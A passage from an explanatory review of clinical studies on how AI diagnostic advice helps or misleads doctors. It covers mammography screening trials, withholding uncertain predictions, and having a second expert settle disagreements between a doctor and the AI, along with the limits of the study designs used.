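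Missing prompts may not account for the whole 25-point gap between the two groups. Readers with prompts also cleared more of the healthy women and recalled fewer of the cancers that the software had marked correctly, though a correct prompt should not make anyone miss a cancer. The researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random, so the readers with prompts may have been stricter about recalling anyone. If greater strictness had roughly halved the odds of recall for every cancer, as needed to explain the first row of the table, it would have lowered recall of the unmarked cancers from 46% to about 29%. The missing prompts would then account for only the remaining eight points. This estimate is rough, because the difference on correctly marked cancers was not statistically significant, and seeing few prompts might itself have made readers stricter.

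In Taib and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, readers also found far fewer of the cancers that the software missed. The same people read with and without AI, so differences between groups can't explain the result. The fixed order of reading is a different weakness. Because the two experiments have different weaknesses but similar results, it is more likely that the lack of a prompt causes readers to miss cancers.

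### A result that rests on six readers

The evidence that prompts especially harm the best readers is weaker. Povyakalo and colleagues chose their cutoffs for grouping readers after seeing where the effects were largest, and the intervals in their table don't account for that choice. A cutoff of 0.60 instead of 0.65 would have put more readers in the best group and perhaps made the group's loss smaller. They describe the analysis as exploratory. The original British researchers had looked for a difference between more and less able readers and found no evidence of one.

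Chance may also have helped put the six readers in the top group. The researchers ranked readers by their unprompted results, then used the same results as the baseline for measuring the effect of the prompts, so ordinary inconsistency can again look like an effect of the software. Without prompts, the six found 40.4% of the harder cancers, compared with 30.6% for all 50 readers. If that advantage were entirely luck, the six would have dropped by about ten points on a second unprompted reading, and the software would account for fewer than five of the 14.5 points.

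Luck probably explains less than that, because a reader's rank also depended on how many healthy women she cleared. Povyakalo and colleagues dismiss the problem for a different reason, which is that readers' discriminating ability was not significantly related to their sensitivity without prompts (p = 0.08). But a p-value of 0.08 among 50 readers is poor evidence that no relation exists, and the six readers had higher sensitivity on the cancers in question. It would have been better to rank readers on half of the cases and measure the effect on the other half, much as Yu and colleagues did for chest X-rays.

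The choice of harder cancers does not create the same problem. Some cancers were in that group partly because readers happened to do badly on them without prompts, so chance alone would tend to make the results slightly better with prompts, but the six readers did worse.

It is also uncertain whether missing prompts caused the loss. If they did, the loss should be concentrated among cancers the software failed to mark. When Povyakalo and colleagues split the cancers by whether the software had marked them correctly, the most discriminating readers showed no statistically significant loss in either group. The regression's largest estimated drop, from 71% to 28%, was for cancers the software had marked correctly. But that estimate is for a reader with an ability score of 0.758, at the top of the range, where the model had hardly any data.

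The reanalysis therefore gives good reason to look for opposite effects behind an average effect of zero, but only weak evidence that the best readers are the ones who do worse. A new experiment could settle this by defining top readers in advance and including far more than six.

### What the Swedish trial measured

The AI systems in today's screening programmes are neural networks that score the whole examination as well as marking regions. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested one of them. Between April 2021 and December 2022, its researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to standard screening, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

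In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, so roughly nine in ten women in the AI group had one reader instead of two.

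Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in 2026, after two years of follow-up. The figures below are from Sánchez's review.

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031). The trial's main purpose, however, was to test whether AI screening would let more interval cancers through, and AI screening met the trial's test for being no worse. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. *AI support in breast cancer screening*, an announcement from Lund University, which ran the trial, reports this as 12% fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). The 95% interval runs from a reduction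 of about a third to an increase of nearly a fifth, so the trial did not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were large (38 against 48) or of an aggressive type (43 against 59), which is encouraging, though the numbers are small.

The rise in sensitivity came mainly from the extra cancers found at screening. The trial's rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76. Sensitivity is the number found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 338 ÷ 420 with AI and 262 ÷ 355 without. The AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, and the gap should have been far larger if most of the 76 extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced within two years. Many of the extra cancers would probably have appeared at a later screening, and some might never have caused illness.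 Finding a slow-growing cancer early may still help the patient, but the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm).

This is strong evidence for a health service deciding whether to adopt the whole arrangement. Radiologists using AI found more cancers with far fewer readings and no apparent increase in false alarms. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce it.

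The trial is much less informative about how advice affects radiologists. Radiologists in the AI group saw the software's marks, but most women in that group also had one reader instead of two. The marks might have helped so much that losing the second reader hardly mattered. Or they might have helped less, and having fewer readers did little harm because the rule for assigning a second reader picked the right women. Separating these explanations would require two more groups, one in which two radiologists read every mammogram with the marks, and one in which the AI chose the number of readers but showed them nothing.

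The trial also cannot show which women lost a diagnosis that standard reading would have made, because radiologists read each woman's mammogram under only one of the two arrangements. Eleven fewer interval cancers could mean that the AI prevented 11 and caused none, or prevented 40 and caused 29.

Losses are most likely among cancers with low scores. In a retrospective comparison of AI versions, the one used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. The other 12.9% would have gone to a single reader under MASAI's rule. A radiologist who knows the rule can also infer from being the only reader that the score was below the top, so she could be reassured in the same way as the readers who saw no prompt. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5%, which would halve the number of cancers sent to a single reader. Both versions gave the top score to about 45%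 of interval cancers, though some of these are not visible at the previous screening.

A Korean study comes closer to isolating the effect of advice, because one radiologist reads each mammogram in Korea's national programme and adding AI does not change the number of readers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in recall. Detection was 13.8% higher with AI, about half the increase in MASAI. The study was not a randomised trial, but it suggests that advice from current AI raises detection on balance, which Taylor and colleagues could not show for the older prompts.

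### When the AI reads first and a radiologist decides

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) compared how radiologists respond to opinions from AI and from colleagues. The first reader, either the AI or one of five radiologists, drew boxes around suspicious areas. Four other radiologists served as second readers, and each judged the same 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The second reader saw the image with the boxes, could accept or dismiss each box or add her own, and made the final decision. The researchers decided at random whether the first opinion came from the AI or a person, and whether the second reader was told which. The AI's boxes looked the same as the radiologists'. One of the study's authors works for the company that makes the AI.

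The second reader was more likely to correct a wrong first opinion if it came from the AI than if it came from a radiologist. After adjustment for whether the first opinion was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were 2.14 times as high when the AI read first (95% interval 1.45 to 3.15). Yet final decisions were less accurate when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%).

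Both can be true because the AI made many more mistakes in its first opinions, which were right for 74.0% of breasts, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists. The table shows the results for 1,000 breasts under each arrangement. Its two middle rows are estimates based on how often the second reader agreed with the first, which was 80.3% of the time when the first reader was the AI and 92.8% when it was a radiologist. These estimates are approximate because some of the paper's other counts do not quite fit the percentages.

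| Per 1,000 breasts | AI reads first | Radiologist reads first |
|---|---|---|
| First opinion wrong | 260 | 155 |
| Wrong opinion corrected | about 133 | about 39 |
| Correct opinion overturned | about 65 | about 34 |
| Final decision wrong | 192 | 150 |

Second readers corrected about half of the AI's errors but only a quarter of the radiologists' errors. They would have had to correct two-thirds of the AI's errors to make as few mistakes as they did after a colleague's opinion.

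Sossavi and colleagues interpret the higher rate of correction as greater scrutiny of the AI. The AI's mistakes may also have been easier to spot. Most were false alarms, and some marked features that a radiologist would rarely mistake for cancer. Second readers dismissed 63% of its false alarms on large harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on harmless masses, which look more like tumours. Adjusting for whether a first opinion was wrong does not account for how hard the error was to recognise. A fairer test would show readers the same image with the same wrong box, telling some that it came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI.

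The estimates also suggest that second readers overturned roughly 9% of the AI's correct opinions, compared with about 4% of a colleague's. Thirteen times, a second reader dismissed a cancer that the AI had correctly boxed, but none dismissed a cancer that a radiologist had boxed. The readers therefore seem to have been more willing to reject any opinion from the AI, which improved their decisions when the AI was wrong and worsened them when it was right.

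The paper attributes the lower final accuracy to the AI raising too many false alarms, which accounts for most of the difference because most of the breasts were healthy. But the final decisions also caught a smaller share of cancers when the AI read first (85.2%) than when a radiologist did (90.7%), although the AI and the radiologists had found almost the same share as first readers (83.6% and 84.3%). The 13 dismissed cancers are about 7% of the cancer readings in the AI-first group, enough to explain the whole 5.5-point gap.

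Missing boxes may also have done harm. In 32 of the 45 readings in which the final decision missed a cancer, the first reader had missed it too. The second readers gave no opinion before seeing the boxes, so no one knows in how many of those 32 readings they would have found the cancer without them.

Telling second readers whether an AI or a human had read first made them better at catching mistakes. They corrected an error in 19.1% of readings when they knew and 13.6% when they did not (p = 0.029). The paper's abstract presents this as an effect of disclosing that the first reader was an AI, but the figures combine AI and human first readers, so they can't show that disclosing the AI in particular helped.

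This experiment produced far more false alarms than normal practice. Adjusted to the share of women who have cancer in ordinary screening, the results imply that radiologists would recall 208 women per 1,000 with the AI reading first and 168 with a radiologist reading first. In an interim analysis of MASAI, radiologists recalled 22 per 1,000 with AI and 20 without. The second readers in the experiment had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and the researchers had set the AI's threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity, which produced many more false alarms. A higher threshold would have removed some of these and might have led second readers to take the remaining boxes more seriously, including those around real cancers, but the AI would have left more cancers unmarked.

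## Withholding advice, or combining judgements made separately

In Sossavi and colleagues' breast-screening experiment, radiologists who saw the AI's marks dismissed some correct ones and accepted some wrong ones. A hospital could try to avoid both mistakes by changing when doctors see the AI's answer. It could hide predictions that are likely to mislead, or use an AI that gives no answer when its confidence is low. It could also collect the doctor's and the AI's answers separately and ask another doctor to settle disagreements. Agarwal and colleagues' policy for chest X-rays went further and left some cases to the AI alone. Hiding predictions also removes some helpful advice, doctors may overlook disease when the AI gives no answer, and collecting separate answers can take more of doctors' time.

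### Hiding the predictions most likely to mislead

Researchers in China asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to diagnose tears of the anterior cruciate ligament, which stabilises the knee. Nine were sports medicine experts, 16 were training in that field, and 15 were other orthopaedic doctors. Each read 200 MRI scans twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI and once without. Half started with the AI. They also had the patient's history and examination findings. The AI gave a diagnosis and a confidence level, which was its accuracy on earlier scans for which it had produced similar output.

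The clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with the AI. The experts improved from 96.5% to 98.2%, and the orthopaedic doctors from 79.0% to 95.5%. The table divides all 8,000 pairs of readings by whether the AI was right.

| Diagnosis without AI, then with AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 79.9% | 5.3% |
| Wrong, right | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| Right, wrong | 0.3% | 1.7% |
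| Wrong, wrong | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The AI was right in 90.9% of readings, so the clinicians reached complementarity, unlike those in most of the experiments described so far. Knowing the patient's history probably helped them, since the AI had only the scan.

The 1.7% represents 132 harmful switches, which make up 45.5% of the 290 errors that clinicians made with the AI. The share is so high partly because they made far fewer errors with the AI than without it, when they made about 1,020. Some of the 132 may be ordinary inconsistency, because clinicians changed from wrong to right in 0.8% of readings even though the AI's prediction was wrong. Still, the AI probably misled clinicians more often than they realised. All 20 whom the researchers interviewed afterwards denied that it had misled them.

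To predict when the AI would mislead, the researchers classed each reading as a harmful switch, a helpful switch or neither. They then used a regression to estimate the chance of each outcome from the AI's output on a scale from 0 to 1, the clinician's group, and the share of clinicians who had misjudged the scan unaided. Harmful switches were more likely than helpful ones when the AI's output was between about 0.10 and 0.88, but less likely near 0 and 1, where the AI was most certain.

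Sixteen of the 200 scans fell in that middle range. To estimate the effect of withholding the AI's predictions for those scans, the researchers replaced the assisted diagnoses with the same clinicians' unaided ones.

| | All predictions shown | 16 scans' predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful switches | 833 | 806 |
| Harmful switches | 132 | 77 |
| All errors | 290 | 265 |
| Accuracy | 96.4% | 96.7% |

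Withholding these predictions would have prevented 42% of the harmful switches and only 3% of the helpful ones. The rule loses little good advice because it hides few predictions, whereas hiding the low-confidence predictions in the lung pathology trial would have lost far more. The rule would still have improved accuracy on the knee scans by only 0.3 points. The other 77 harmful switches occurred when the AI was wrong and its output was close to 0 or 1, and no rule based on the output alone can prevent those without hiding a great deal of good advice.

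The clinicians could have ignored the misleading predictions, because they saw the AI's confidence level and the researchers had warned them not to rely on the AI when its confidence was low. For outputs between about 0.05 and 0.53, the displayed confidence was only 25%, which meant that the AI's diagnosis was more likely to be wrong than right. The clinicians were still less accurate with the AI than without it in that range. A warning may therefore not be enough if the prediction stays on the screen.

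The estimated benefit is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the range and tested it on the same 200 scans. They also assumed that a clinician who knows the AI has withheld its prediction will read the scan as she would without AI.

In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) also simulated withholding AI advice, but for predictions of death, intensive care and readmission rather than diagnoses from images. A second model flagged predictions likely to be unreliable. When the AI was better than the clinicians, withholding those predictions improved overall performance without widening differences in error rates between patient groups. When the clinicians were better, relying on them alone was often at least as fair. A hospital would therefore need to know how accurate both its doctors and its AI are before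 choosing which predictions to withhold.

### How doctors interpret an AI's silence

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors behave the same when an AI withholds its prediction as they do when there is no AI. As in the team's earlier experiment with biased AI, the patients had acute respiratory failure, caused by pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a combination of these, or something else. The 259 clinicians read a summary of each case with a chest X-ray and laboratory results, rated the likelihood of each condition and chose treatments.

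Each clinician assessed three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of those six, the AI was wrong about at least one condition. One randomly chosen group of clinicians saw all of its predictions, while the other saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide what to hide, and also hid a few correct predictions to imitate an imperfect system. The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's predictions were inaccurate.

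| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Conditions wrongly diagnosed | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Abstention restored diagnostic accuracy almost to its level without AI, but clinicians missed more conditions and wrongly diagnosed fewer. They seem to have recognised disease about as well as they did without AI but to have been less willing to diagnose it. They also missed more needed treatments, with no offsetting drop in unneeded ones.

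Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians assumed the condition was absent when the AI gave no advice. Before continuing, everyone in the abstention group had to select a statement that the AI might or might not believe the patient had the condition, so they could recognise the right interpretation, but they may not have applied it to every case. Mammogram readers apparently made a similar inference when older software placed no prompt on an image.

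The predictions that remained on the screen may also have drawn doctors' attention away from conditions whose predictions were missing. People tend to judge something as more likely when it comes to mind easily, and a condition with a score beside it comes to mind more easily than one without. A visible prediction can also seem to explain the symptoms. If the AI rates pneumonia as likely and gives no score for heart failure, the doctor may attribute the patient's breathlessness to pneumonia and see less reason to look for a second cause.

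The evidence that withholding AI advice itself causes misses is not conclusive. The increase in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the increase in missed diagnoses was not. Jabbour and colleagues preregistered diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome, but their paper presents the treatment results first. All the clinicians also assessed patients without AI first, so they might have become less inclined to treat as the survey went on. A group that assessed all nine patients without AI would have shown whether this happened.

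The comparison between the two AI groups doesn't have that problem, and it favours abstention more. Clinicians who saw the inaccurate predictions missed about as many conditions and treatments as those who saw the message. On these figures, a hospital that now shows every prediction would greatly reduce wrong diagnoses by hiding the inaccurate predictions, with little change in misses. A hospital without AI would have more reason to worry about misses, because Jabbour and colleagues point out that failing to treat acute respiratory failure may do more harm than treating it unnecessarily.

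A real system would also do worse than the one in the experiment, because it would have to estimate which predictions were wrong. It would show some bad advice and hide more good advice. In the experiment, good advice raised diagnostic accuracy from 80% to 86% on the conditions for which the AI was mostly right.

Experience with such tools may reduce the problem. Among clinicians who had used decision-support tools in practice, missed treatments rose only from 35% to 37% when the AI abstained, while among the others they rose from 30% to 43%. But the experienced users were also older and more often physicians rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants, and the researchers did not test the difference for statistical significance.

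Withholding the AI's prediction had a better effect in an experiment where the AI answered only one question. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 members of the public whether photographs from the Serengeti contained an animal. The researchers chose photographs on which the AI was unsure and was right exactly half the time. Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when they saw a message that the AI had deferred to them, without its prediction. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people looked harder because the message signalled a difficult image. Showing the prediction made participants less accurate on average, even when they also saw the message.

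The participants could not as easily mistake a withheld answer for a "no", because the AI gave them no other answers to compare it with. Most medical AI that covers several findings is closer to the version Jabbour and colleagues tested. A system could instead hide all its predictions for a patient whenever its confidence in any one of them was low. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, that would have hidden 41 predictions that were mostly correct along with the 28 that were mostly wrong, and they did not test whether it would have prevented the misses.

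### Letting a second expert settle disagreements

Hiding advice selectively requires someone to predict when it will mislead. The hybrid confirmation tree, a method from Berger and colleagues, avoids this by never showing the advice. An expert and an AI each answer without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second expert judges the case, also without seeing the AI's answer, and her answer is final. The experts never have to judge the AI, so they only need to be good at diagnosing the case.

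The gain-and-loss formula from the first section still applies, with the second expert's answer in place of take-up. If all errors are independent and the two experts are equally accurate, the second expert sides with a correct AI with probability pH and with a wrong one with probability 1 − pH. The formula then simplifies to

change = pH × (1 − pH) × (2 × pAI − 1)

If their errors are independent, a majority vote between two equally accurate readers and an AI is more accurate than one reader alone whenever the AI is right more than half the time. With the 85% accurate AI from the first section, two readers who are each right in 60% of cases would reach 76.8%, compared with 75.2% for one such reader who sees the advice. Two 95% readers would reach 98.3%, compared with 94.3% for one who sees the advice. The stronger readers benefit because a wrong AI can overrule a correct diagnosis only if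 the second reader makes the same mistake.

Errors are not independent in practice, so Berger and colleagues tested the method on the ten datasets behind the take-up rates in the first section. They paired the unaided answers of different people who had judged the same case, and compared the results with those of people who had seen the AI's advice. Separate answers were more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 points when pooled (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). They were also clearly more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons with advice that included an explanation. They did worse in three, all from a task in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and were right only 51% of the time unaided, so a second person's answer was close to a guess and of little use.

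Separate answers were right 10.4 percentage points more often than advised ones when the AI was right, and 11.9 points less often when it was wrong. At those rates, separate answers are more accurate overall as long as the AI is right in more than about 53% of cases, and it was right in 77%.

In the pooled data, experts who saw the advice adopted it in 34% of the 21 cases per 100 where only the AI was right, which corrected about 7 answers. They rejected it in 80% of the 13 cases per 100 where only they were right, and lost about 3 correct answers by accepting it in the rest. A second expert sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right but rejected it only 47% of the time when it was wrong.

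| Per 100 cases | AI's advice shown | Second expert settles disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected | 7.1 | 14.9 |
| Correct answers lost | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| Net gain | +4.5 | +8.0 |

Keeping the judgements apart gives higher accuracy than showing the advice, but it loses more than twice as many correct answers. These are lost when the AI and a colleague overrule an expert, even though she hasn't changed her mind. On these figures, a hospital would do better to show the advice if it considers losing a correct diagnosis more than about 1.8 times as bad as failing to correct a wrong one.

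The losses are high because the second expert often makes the same mistake as the AI. The second expert sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was correct and 53% of the time when it was wrong. If their errors were independent, the second figure would be only 29%.

Always accepting the AI's answer would also have produced a net gain of 8 points, since it would have corrected 21 wrong answers and overturned 13 correct ones. On average, the second expert therefore added little accuracy beyond that of the AI alone. An earlier paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), tested the method on six datasets, two of them on skin cancer. The method did worse than the AI alone on all six. The paper's calculations suggest that it can beat both the AI and a vote among three people only when the AI is about as accurate as the experts and makes largely different mistakes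 from theirs.

The stronger argument for the method is that at least one person approves every final answer, which would not be true if the AI were used alone. The method loses about half as many correct answers as always following the AI would.

### Discrimination and response bias

People may gain too little from an AI's advice because they can't tell when it is right, or because they are reluctant to follow it at all. Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory, a model of how people tell a signal from noise, to separate these two problems.

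In the model, each piece of advice that contradicts the expert seems more or less convincing to her. Correct advice seems more convincing on average, but some wrong advice seems more convincing than some correct advice. She adopts whatever passes her threshold. Her discrimination, d′, is the distance between the average impressions that correct and wrong advice make on her, measured in standard deviations. Her response bias, c, shows how far her threshold is from the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means that she tends to reject advice, whatever its quality. Both can be calculated from take-up:

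d′ = z(take-up of correct advice) − z(take-up of wrong advice)

c = −½ × [z(take-up of correct advice) + z(take-up of wrong advice)]

Here z converts a percentage to a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 16% about −1. For the pooled take-up rates of 34% and 20%, z is −0.41 and −0.84. Discrimination is therefore 0.43, which is weak, and response bias is 0.63, which indicates a clear tendency to reject advice.

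The next table uses the same model to show what would happen if people improved in one respect.

| | Take-up of correct advice | Take-up of wrong advice | Net gain per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed (d′ = 0.43, c = 0.63) | 34% | 20% | +4.5 |
| No response bias (d′ = 0.43, c = 0) | 59% | 41% | +6.9 |
| Better discrimination (d′ = 1.05, c = 0.63) | 46% | 12% | +8.0 |

Encouraging people to trust the AI more would raise their accuracy, but it would also double the correct answers they gave up, from 2.6 to 5.4 per 100 cases. Because they discriminate so weakly between correct and incorrect advice, they would be most accurate if they accepted about nine in ten of the AI answers that contradict their own, but they would then give up more than ten correct answers per 100 cases. Only better discrimination would both increase the gains and reduce the losses, and it would have to more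 than double to match the result of consulting a second expert.

The knee MRI experiment suggests that clinicians can tell correct advice from wrong advice. They took up about 97% of correct advice and 24% of wrong advice (a d′ of about 2.6). The AI's confidence levels probably helped, because it was nearly always right when its output was close to 0 or 1, although the levels failed in the middle range. Keeping the judgements separate would probably not have improved accuracy. Even if all errors had been independent, adding a second clinician would have brought accuracy to about 96.3%, compared with 96.4% for clinicians who saw the AI's advice.

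### What the extra expert costs

The second expert has to judge every case on which the first expert and the AI disagree, which was 20% to 49% of cases in the ten datasets. The table gives the figures for the medical datasets, with the number of extra judgements needed for each additional correct answer. The colon data come from the endoscopists tested by Reverberi and colleagues.

| Dataset | Advantage over showing advice, in points (95% interval) | Cases needing a second expert | Extra judgements per additional correct answer |
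|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, 109 dermatologists | 3.3 (1.0 to 5.7) | 33% | 10 |
| Skin lesions, 20 dermatologists | 4.7 (−3.3 to 12.1) | 35% | 7 |
| Colon growths, experts | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.5) | 20% | 9 |
| Colon growths, less experienced | 1.1 (−0.1 to 2.5) | 25% | 22 |

Three of these four gains are smaller than the pooled 4.45 points. More than half of all cases came from an experiment in which members of the public predicted whether offenders would be arrested again, and the gain there was 5.8 points. The pooled figure is therefore better evidence about that task than about doctors. The intervals for two of the medical datasets include zero.

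The comparison also favours separate answers because it sets one advised expert against a method that often uses two experts, so some of the gain may come from having a second opinion. A fairer test would show the first expert the AI's advice and call in a second expert whenever the first still disagreed with it. This would use at least some of the same extra labour and could show how much the independence of the answers contributes to the gain.

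How well separate answers do against shown advice depends heavily on the second expert's skill. Berger and colleagues divided people in five of the datasets into low, middle and high performers according to their unaided accuracy. Separate answers beat shown advice by 5.6 to 17 points when the second expert was a high performer, depending on the first expert's skill, but did up to 3.3 points worse when the second expert was a low performer. A hospital could therefore let trainees read first and ask its best specialists to settle only the disagreements.

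The method can save labour when several doctors already read each case. The earlier paper by Berger and colleagues compares it with a majority vote, in which two people answer and a third decides if they disagree. Replacing one of the people with an AI required 28% to 44% fewer human judgements and was more accurate in all six datasets, by up to 10.4 points for magnified images of skin lesions.

The hospital can also adjust the AI to reduce the type of error it most wants to avoid. If the AI flags more cases as cancer, it and the first expert will less often miss the same cancer. More healthy patients will need a second judgement, but a person still has to agree before any of them is diagnosed with cancer. Adjusting the AI this way gives some protection against missed disease, which was the weakness of abstention.

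### A test with real disagreements in breast screening

Berger and colleagues simulated the second expert using answers from people who did not know they were settling disagreements. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, asked 22 readers to settle actual disagreements. British screening centres already use two readers per mammogram and send disputed cases to arbitration. The researchers, some of whom were Google employees, took archived mammograms of 50,000 women from two London centres and replaced the second reader's original decision with a Google AI's. Pairs of readers then arbitrated under each centre's usual rules and, unlike Berger and colleagues' second experts, could see the AI's marks.

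After arbitration, the arrangement with AI was about as accurate as two human readers. Sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%. Both sensitivities were low because the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screenings or at the next screening three years later, many of which a reader could not have been expected to find.

Arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283, because the AI disagreed with the first reader more often than a second human reader had. The increase was 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and 22% at the one that arbitrated every recall. Total work still fell, because each woman needed one initial reading instead of two. Warren and colleagues estimate that reading time fell by 40%, but their published totals imply a reduction of about a third when an arbitration counts as five ordinary readings,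 as they assume. A larger companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found a reduction of 32.1%, with 60% more arbitrations. The same arrangement would add work in a service where only one doctor reads each image.

Arbitration also removed most of the AI's potential benefit. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, compared with 15.4% for two human readers. Afterwards, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%. The arbitrators cleared 93 women with cancer whom the AI had correctly recommended for recall. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 appeared between screenings, and 52 were found at the next screening.

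Some of the AI evidence that the arbitrators rejected in these cases was wrong. Experts had recorded the location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of them the AI had marked the wrong place. An arbitrator who looked there and saw healthy tissue had good reason to disagree, even though the woman had cancer. The AI had marked the cancer and nothing else in only 24 cases, and in those the arbitrators overruled a correct answer.

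## What the study designs can and cannot measure

Many of the experiments described so far counted lost diagnoses by comparing one doctor's two readings of the same image. The AI did not cause all of those losses, because doctors sometimes read the same image differently a second time, even without AI advice. Experiments with separate groups of doctors avoid that problem, but they can't show which doctors lost a correct diagnosis.

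### Diagnoses that change without advice

*Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* (Bänfer, Diezko and colleagues, 2026) measured how often pathologists contradict themselves. PD-L1 is a protein on tumour cells, and the share of cells that carry it helps doctors decide whether a patient with lung cancer should receive immunotherapy. The cut-offs that matter for treatment are 1% and 50%. On a two-day course, pathologists estimated this share for 15 cases, and again the next day after the cases had been relabelled. The two estimates fell on opposite sides of the 1% cut-off in 4.1% of 4,441 pairs, and of the 50% cut-off in 8.6%.

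The course included many cases close to the cut-offs, which makes such changes more likely. But the pathologists may have remembered some cases from the day before. The company that ran the courses also carried out the study.

These rates are high enough to affect how we interpret the study by Rosbach and colleagues, whose pathologists also judged a percentage against a cut-off. If 8.6% of their 560 estimates had crossed the 25% cut-off on a second look without advice, there would have been about 48 changes. Rosbach and colleagues counted 67 switches to the AI's side. Some of the 48 changes would have been away from the AI's side, but ordinary inconsistency could still explain a good part of the 67.

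Consistency also depends on the diagnosis. In *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (Jackson, Frederick and colleagues, 2016), pathologists from eight US states read 60 breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart. According to *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, which cites these results, the pathologists repeated their own diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer, 84% for early cancer confined to the milk ducts, and only 53% for atypia, meaning abnormal cells that are not cancer. An experiment on atypia without a control group could therefore record many "lost" diagnoses even if its AI had no effect.

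To separate the effect of AI advice from the effect of rereading, a study needs a comparable group that rereads without AI. Suppose doctors make 500 correct first readings, then reread the images with AI and change 8% of those diagnoses, or 40, to wrong ones. If the group without AI does the same with 5%, or 25 of 500, then only 15 of the 40 changes are attributable to the AI. With 500 correct first readings in each group, the 95% interval for that estimate runs from about 0 to 30, and it would be wider if the readings came from a few doctors and images.

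The 15 is also the net result of two effects, because wrong advice can lead a doctor to drop a correct diagnosis and correct advice can prevent that. The next table splits the same invented example by whether the AI was right.

| | Correct first readings | Lost without AI | Lost with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 400 | 16 | 8 | −8 |
| AI wrong | 100 | 9 | 32 | +23 |
| All | 500 | 25 | 40 | +15 |

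Here doctors lost 23 correct diagnoses because of wrong advice and saved eight because of correct advice. To separate these two effects, researchers have to run the AI on the control group's images too and record its predictions without showing them to the doctors.

Inconsistency also turns wrong answers into right ones, so it can inflate the numbers of both lost and recovered diagnoses without changing average accuracy. Counting the switches from wrong to right in cases where the AI was wrong gives a rough correction for studies that had no control group. In the knee MRI experiment, clinicians made about 65 such switches, so a similar number of the 132 harmful switches were probably due to inconsistency too. The AI probably caused the other 70 or so. The true number would be higher if, in some of those 65 readings, clinicians chose the opposite answer because the AI displayed very low confidence.

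### What each design gives up

If the AI's prediction appears straight after the doctor's first answer, any revision is probably a response to the advice or to looking at the image again, because she has had little time to change her mind for other reasons. But since she has just committed herself to a diagnosis, she may defend it more than she would in a clinic where the AI's answer was on the screen from the start. The experiment would then record too few switches, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong. How much this matters for reading images is unclear.

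Martin's analysis of the chest X-ray experiment suggests that the choice of design can alter a conclusion. Among radiologists who saw the AI's prediction on a second look at the same X-ray, each standard deviation of better calibration was associated with an additional gain of 0.81 points. Among those who read with and without AI in separate sessions, the additional gain was 0.15 points. The difference may be due to chance, since the two groups had only 35 and 33 members. Or it may arise because well-calibrated radiologists make better use of a second look, with or without AI.

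A washout of several weeks removes the commitment but allows more inconsistency. Starting half the doctors with AI balances out practice effects on average, but the counts of individual changes still include the inconsistency. This is why the lung trial had 20 losses on cases where the AI was right.

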